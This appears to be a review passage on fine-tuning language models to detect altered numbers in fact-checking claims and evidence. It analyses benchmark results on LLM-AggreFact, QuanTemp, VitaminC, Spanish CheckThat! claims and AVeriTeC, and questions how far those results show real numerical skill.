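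Models that judge long answers without a supplied document tend to accept too many unsupported claims. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *EAVer* that Qwen3-8B, a small language model, marked 89% of unsupported claims as supported when it had no special training or web search. Even Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 69%. Qwen3-8B accepted 42% after it was trained on synthetic examples of searching and checking and given access to search. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training from that of the search.

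### LLM-AggreFact scores in 2026

*GauntletScore* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 79.5% on the 11 datasets now in LLM-AggreFact and describes this as equal to the best published systems in November 2026. Jev, a general-purpose model, scores 78.6% (±1 point) in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026). On the ten original datasets, GauntletScore averages 78.7%, only 4 points more than the small MiniCheck model and 3.4 more than GPT-4 in early 2024. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the benchmark itself probably limits the scores.

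ExpertQA supports this explanation. GPT-4 scored 59.2% on it, MiniCheck 59.0% and GauntletScore 60.0%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. In Seo and colleagues' sample, ExpertQA also had more debatable cases than any other LLM-AggreFact dataset, and their review reduced its unsupported examples from 50 to 29. *InFi-Check* (2026) reports a macro-F1 of 72.9 for MiniCheck on ExpertQA. The large difference between MiniCheck's two scores suggests that the choice of examples or labels matters more here than the verifier.

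About half of GauntletScore's lead over either of the two models it builds on comes from one dataset of news summaries, AggreFact-CNN, where it gains 9 to 11 points. In the original benchmark, that test set has 558 claims, and only about 56 are unsupported. Each unsupported claim is worth 0.9 points of balanced accuracy, so a gain of 9 points could come from judging ten more of them correctly. In Seo and colleagues' sample from the same dataset, the number of unsupported examples fell from 47 to 21 after review.

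## Altered numbers in claims and in evidence

A single wrong figure can make an otherwise accurate claim false. Aarnes and Setty tested whether fine-tuning can enable a language model to detect such figures, and whether a model that detects them in claims also detects them in evidence. They trained versions of Qwen3, an open-weight language model, on real claims from the QuanTemp dataset.

*QuanTemp* (V, Anand and colleagues, 2024) contains 15,514 claims about quantities or dates that 45 fact-checking organisations had already judged. About 58% are false, 19% are true and 23% are "conflicting", which usually means partly right. A claim can be false even when its figures match those in the evidence. One claim is that under a Republican tax plan, US families making $86,000 would see an average tax increase of $794. Both figures are in the evidence, but the increase applies to only 8 million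 of nearly 122 million households, so the claim is false.

Aarnes and Setty dropped the conflicting claims and kept two verdicts, true and false, which correspond to supported and refuted. They also used gold evidence, which in QuanTemp is text from the fact-checker's article about the claim. Both choices make the task much easier. Sinha and Shrestha (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, kept all three verdicts and used evidence from the web. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to choose among answers that GPT-4o-mini had written, and reached a macro-F1 of only 0.59 on English claims, with an F1 of 0.13 for conflicting claims.

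### Six ways to alter a number

One of the study's examples is a claim that US unemployment was down to 3.5% in February 2020, equalling a fifty-year low. The evidence also gives 3.5 percent. Changing the figure to "six percent" makes the claim false, and the untuned model still called it true. Aarnes and Setty (2025), in *NumPert*, had defined six alterations of this kind. Applied to the unemployment claim, they might give:

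| Alteration | Method | Still true | Made false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeration | Write the number in words | "three point five percent" | "six percent" |
| Approximation | Round it and add "about" | "about 3.5%" | "about 5%" |
| Range | Replace it with an interval | "between 3% and 4%" | "between 5% and 6%" |
| Random | Put in another number of the same length | – | "8.2%" |
| Negation | Add a minus sign | – | "−3.5%" |
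| Masking | Replace it with # signs | – | "####" |

A claim that was originally false stays false under every alteration. The test set contains 1,029 altered claims that went from true to false, 545 that stayed true and 3,722 that were already false, plus 879 unaltered claims. A model that always answered "false" would be right on 87% of the whole set and on all the claims that went from true to false, so high scores on these two measures mean little unless the model also recognises claims that are still true.

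### Ordinary fine-tuning made the model ignore the number

Aarnes and Setty compared the untuned 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 with two fine-tuned versions, both trained with LoRA. One was trained only on unaltered claims, and the other on equal numbers of unaltered and altered ones. The table shows accuracy, with GPT-5.4 Pro, a much larger OpenAI model, for comparison:

| Test claims | Untuned | Trained on unaltered claims | Trained on all alterations | GPT-5.4 Pro |
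|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, unaltered | 86.35% | 95.83% | 93.18% | 78.12% |
| True, altered but still true | 84.92% | 95.78% | 91.38% | 80.28% |
| **True, altered to be false** | **62.80%** | **8.65%** | **97.67%** | **73.96%** |
| Numeration | 69.59% | 7.41% | 96.30% | 86.06% |
| Approximation | 85.05% | 8.63% | 95.68% | 92.70% |
| Range | 82.35% | 9.47% | 95.79% | 93.44% |
| Random | 86.98% | 12.50% | 99.54% | 90.14% |
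| Negation | 27.27% | 7.69% | 98.08% | 39.22% |
| Masking | 8.87% | 5.56% | 100.00% | 17.00% |

The last six rows break down the row in bold. The scores exclude answers that didn't follow the required format, which made up about 18% of the untuned model's answers on claims altered to be false.

Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on true claims by 9 points but lowered accuracy on claims altered to be false from 62.80% to 8.65%. The fine-tuned model rejected 4% of true claims and 9% of claims with a wrong number, so changing the number had little effect on its verdict.

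Aarnes and Setty's explanation is that the training data had no claims that differed from their evidence only in the number. The model could therefore lower its loss by checking whether the two texts matched in general. The claim "The unemployment rate fell to six percent in February 2020" matches its evidence on the subject, the month and nearly every word.

The evidence may also have revealed the verdict. Aarnes and Setty removed the verdict summaries, but an article about a true claim can say elsewhere that the claim is right. A model that learned to rely on such remarks would also accept the altered claim, because the article still confirms the original.

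Adding altered claims makes both shortcuts unreliable, because the same article now appears with a true claim and a false one. VitaminC instead pairs the same claim with two versions of the evidence.

After training on all the alterations, even the smallest Qwen3, with 0.6 billion parameters, reached 88.4% on claims altered to be false. An untuned Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters scored 67.9%. Soft prompt tuning, which trains 20 vectors placed before the input and leaves the model unchanged, reached only 35.8% with the 8-billion-parameter model, though Aarnes and Setty didn't look for the best settings for that method.

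### Alterations missing from the training data

The study reports that the gains extend to kinds of alteration that the model hasn't seen. To test this, Aarnes and Setty left out one kind at a time and tested the model on it:

| Kind left out | Made false: left out | Made false: trained on all | Still true: left out | Still true: trained on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeration | 62.0% | 96.3% | 93.1% | 91.2% |
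| Approximation | 97.8% | 95.7% | 54.0% | 89.2% |
| Range | 95.3% | 95.8% | 65.8% | 93.2% |
| Random | 94.0% | 99.5% | – | – |
| Negation | 67.3% | 98.1% | – | – |
| Masking | 13.4% | 100.0% | – | – |

On claims made false, the model does well on three of the six unseen kinds of alteration. But on two of those three, it does much worse on claims that remain true (the "still true" columns). A model that had never seen approximations rejected 98% of the false ones but also 46% of the true ones. It seems to have treated the word "about" as evidence that a claim was false. A model trained only on unaltered claims and random replacements rejected 82% of true claims that gave a range.

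The model trained on all six kinds seems to compare numbers. When a claim's number is written in words, the model accepts 91% of true claims and rejects 96% of false ones, which it could not do from the wording alone.

Aarnes and Setty offer a different argument for the same conclusion, but it is weak. They argue that a model that merely recognised tampering would gain most where the change is most obvious. Instead, compared with the untuned model, training on all the alterations adds 7.5 points of accuracy when the new number is within 10% of the old one, but only 2.9 points when it is off by more than 100%. However, the untuned model already gets 96.7% of the cases in the second group right, which leaves little room for improvement. Training removes 88% of the remaining errors in that group, compared with 62% in the first.

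### Is a small tuned model better than GPT-5.4 Pro?

On claims altered to be false, the tuned 8-billion-parameter model scores 97.7%, compared with 74.0% for GPT-5.4 Pro. Much of the gap comes from masking. The claim "The US unemployment rate fell to ####" gives no figure for the evidence to contradict, so the natural verdict is "not enough information" (NEI). The study has no such verdict and labels the claim false.

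In the earlier study, Aarnes and Setty found that models often treated the # signs as a blank to fill in. One claim said that state offices had bought "more than $#########" worth of vehicles. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash found a figure of more than $11 million in the evidence and labeled the claim true. Without examples in the prompt, no model got more than 26% of masked claims "right". With one example of each alteration, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 rose from 16% to 68%, but Gemini barely improved.

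Masked claims seem to test knowledge of a labelling convention more than numerical skill. A model tuned on every alteration except masking scored 13% on masked claims, slightly below GPT-5.4 Pro's 17%, although it did very well on the other five kinds of alteration.

Without the masked claims, GPT-5.4 Pro scores about 87% and the tuned model about 97%, based on the study's counts. Negation is also debatable, because models in the earlier study often took the minus sign for a typing error, a reasonable guess when a claim gives an unemployment rate of −3.5%. Without either masked or negated claims, GPT-5.4 Pro rises to about 90% and the tuned model stays at 97%.

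Some of the remaining 7 points may also come from conventions. The earlier study made false numeration claims by raising the number by 10%. In one case, Gemini accepted a claim of $13,200 as essentially true when the figure in the evidence was $12,000. A fact-checker might do the same. GPT-5.4 Pro also rejected 22% of the unaltered true claims, compared with 7% for the tuned model, so it probably applies a stricter standard than the fact-checkers did. The tuned model had thousands of examples to learn their standard from, while GPT-5.4 Pro had only a short instruction.

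The study therefore shows that a small model can beat a much larger one on this dataset after training on it, but not that the small model is better with numbers in general. Each score comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two mean little. Aarnes and Setty tested no frontier model newer than GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released in March 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

### When the number changes in the evidence

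Aarnes and Setty tested the same skill with changes to the evidence rather than the claim, using real Wikipedia edits from VitaminC. They kept supported and refuted claims where the edit had changed a number. This gave 11,887 test examples, including 5,227 contrastive pairs.

The reported metric is pair accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only if both verdicts are right. Suppose a claim says that a film grossed more than $25 million, and an edit changes the figure in the evidence from $24.9 million to $25.1 million. The original evidence refutes the claim and the edited evidence supports it. A model that answers "supported" both times has an accuracy of 50% and a pair accuracy of 0%.

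| Training data | VitaminC accuracy | VitaminC pair accuracy | QuanTemp accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.96% | 84.25% | about 88% |
| QuanTemp with altered claims | 78.35% | 54.45% | 97.52% |
| VitaminC | 98.05% | 96.56% | 80.86% |
| Both | 98.25% | 97.15% | 98.20% |

The last column covers the whole QuanTemp test set, altered and unaltered. The untuned model's 88% is the average of its scores on the groups of claims, weighted by group size.

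Training on altered claims made the model much worse at handling altered evidence. Its pair accuracy was 30 points below that of the untuned model. In a typical error, it took "$24.9 million" as support for "grossed more than $25 million". Aarnes and Setty conclude that it checks whether two numbers are roughly equal and overlooks the words "more than". This is how that rule would work on three possible pieces of evidence for the same claim:

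| Evidence | Correct verdict | Verdict if "roughly equal" is enough |
|---|---|---|
| $24.9 million | Refuted | Supported |
| $25.1 million | Supported | Supported |
| $40 million | Supported | Refuted |

The tuned model accepted the refuting sentence in 31.5% of pairs and rejected the supporting one in 15.0%. The untuned model made each of these errors in fewer than 9% of pairs.

Checking whether the numbers in the claim and the evidence are roughly equal works well on QuanTemp's altered claims, where true claims usually have a number close to the one in the evidence and false claims have one further from it. Many VitaminC claims state a limit, because Schuster and colleagues suggested wording such as "more than z confirmed cases" to its annotators.

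The altered claims may teach this mistake directly. One of the study's examples changes "over 30 million filed" to "over 10–15 million filed" and labels the result false. But if over 30 million people filed, over 15 million did too, so the altered claim is literally true. A model trained on such labels learns to reject a limit far from the real figure, even when the figure satisfies it.

Another possible cause is that fine-tuning stopped the model from reasoning in writing. The untuned model writes several hundred tokens before its verdict, while the tuned ones give only the verdict. Asking the tuned model to extract and compare the numbers step by step didn't bring the reasoning back, and pair accuracy fell to 46%. A prompt that explained how limits work raised it to 69%, still 15 points below the untuned model. Testing the untuned model with its reasoning switched off would show how much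 of the gap comes from losing the written reasoning.

Training on VitaminC fixes the problem on VitaminC, but the resulting model gets only 80.86% on QuanTemp, less than it would get by always answering "false". It also has difficulty with unaltered QuanTemp claims, scoring 79.3% when always answering "false" would score 70.0%. Its training evidence had a median length of 26 words, while QuanTemp's test articles have a median of 535, so it may be bad at finding the relevant figure in a long text.

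Aarnes and Setty describe robustness to altered claims and to altered evidence as separate skills. Their results show that training for one does not replace training for the other. But the two datasets also differ in evidence length, the source of the claims and the number of claims with limits, and any of these differences could explain the failed transfer. A cleaner test would alter the numbers in QuanTemp's own evidence and leave the claims unchanged.

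Training on both datasets works very well. The combined model slightly outperforms each specialised model on that model's own test set, although it also had about twice as many training examples. Both scores are in-domain, so they don't show how the model would do on a third kind of numerical claim. Part of its 98% on VitaminC may also come from learning some of the wrong labels that Nahum and colleagues found in that dataset.

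### Spanish claims and AVeriTeC

Aarnes and Setty also took the model trained on altered English claims and tested it on Spanish claims, without any Spanish training examples. The Spanish claims come from CheckThat!, an annual fact-checking competition. Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026), in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, count 2,808 of them. Aarnes and Setty kept the 2,633 that contain a usable quantity and applied every alteration except masking.

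Training raised overall accuracy only from 96.4% to 97.4%, but 95.8% of the test examples are false, so there was little room to improve. On true claims altered to be false, accuracy rose from 73.7% to 97.1%. On altered claims that were still true, it hardly changed, going from 79.0% to 79.5%.

The untuned model's score of 73.7% is unreliable because the model gave a usable answer for only 175 of the 717 claims altered to be false. The scoring software ignored answers that weren't in the exact format it required. Counting those as errors lowers the score to 18.0%. The fairest comparison uses the 9,090 test examples of all kinds for which both models gave a usable answer. On those, training raised accuracy from 96.4% to 98.8%, a statistically significant gain.

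The ability to spot a wrong number seems to carry over to Spanish, but this test, like the translated version of FEVER, changes little besides the language. The evidence is again a long fact-checking article, and the alterations follow the same rules.

The AVeriTeC test, which used 119 real claims and altered versions of them, showed no gain in accuracy from fine-tuning. The untuned model gave usable answers for 469 of the 750 examples and was right on 95.3% of them. The tuned model was right on 94.2% of the same examples, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tuned model also answered the other 281, so Aarnes and Setty describe its advantage as coverage.

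Even that advantage may come partly from answer formatting. For one of Aarnes and Setty's other prompts, the software rejected 58% of the untuned model's answers on QuanTemp, but nearly all of these contained a valid verdict inside a longer text. When they extracted those verdicts, the failure rate fell to 2%. They don't report the same correction for the Spanish or AVeriTeC tests.
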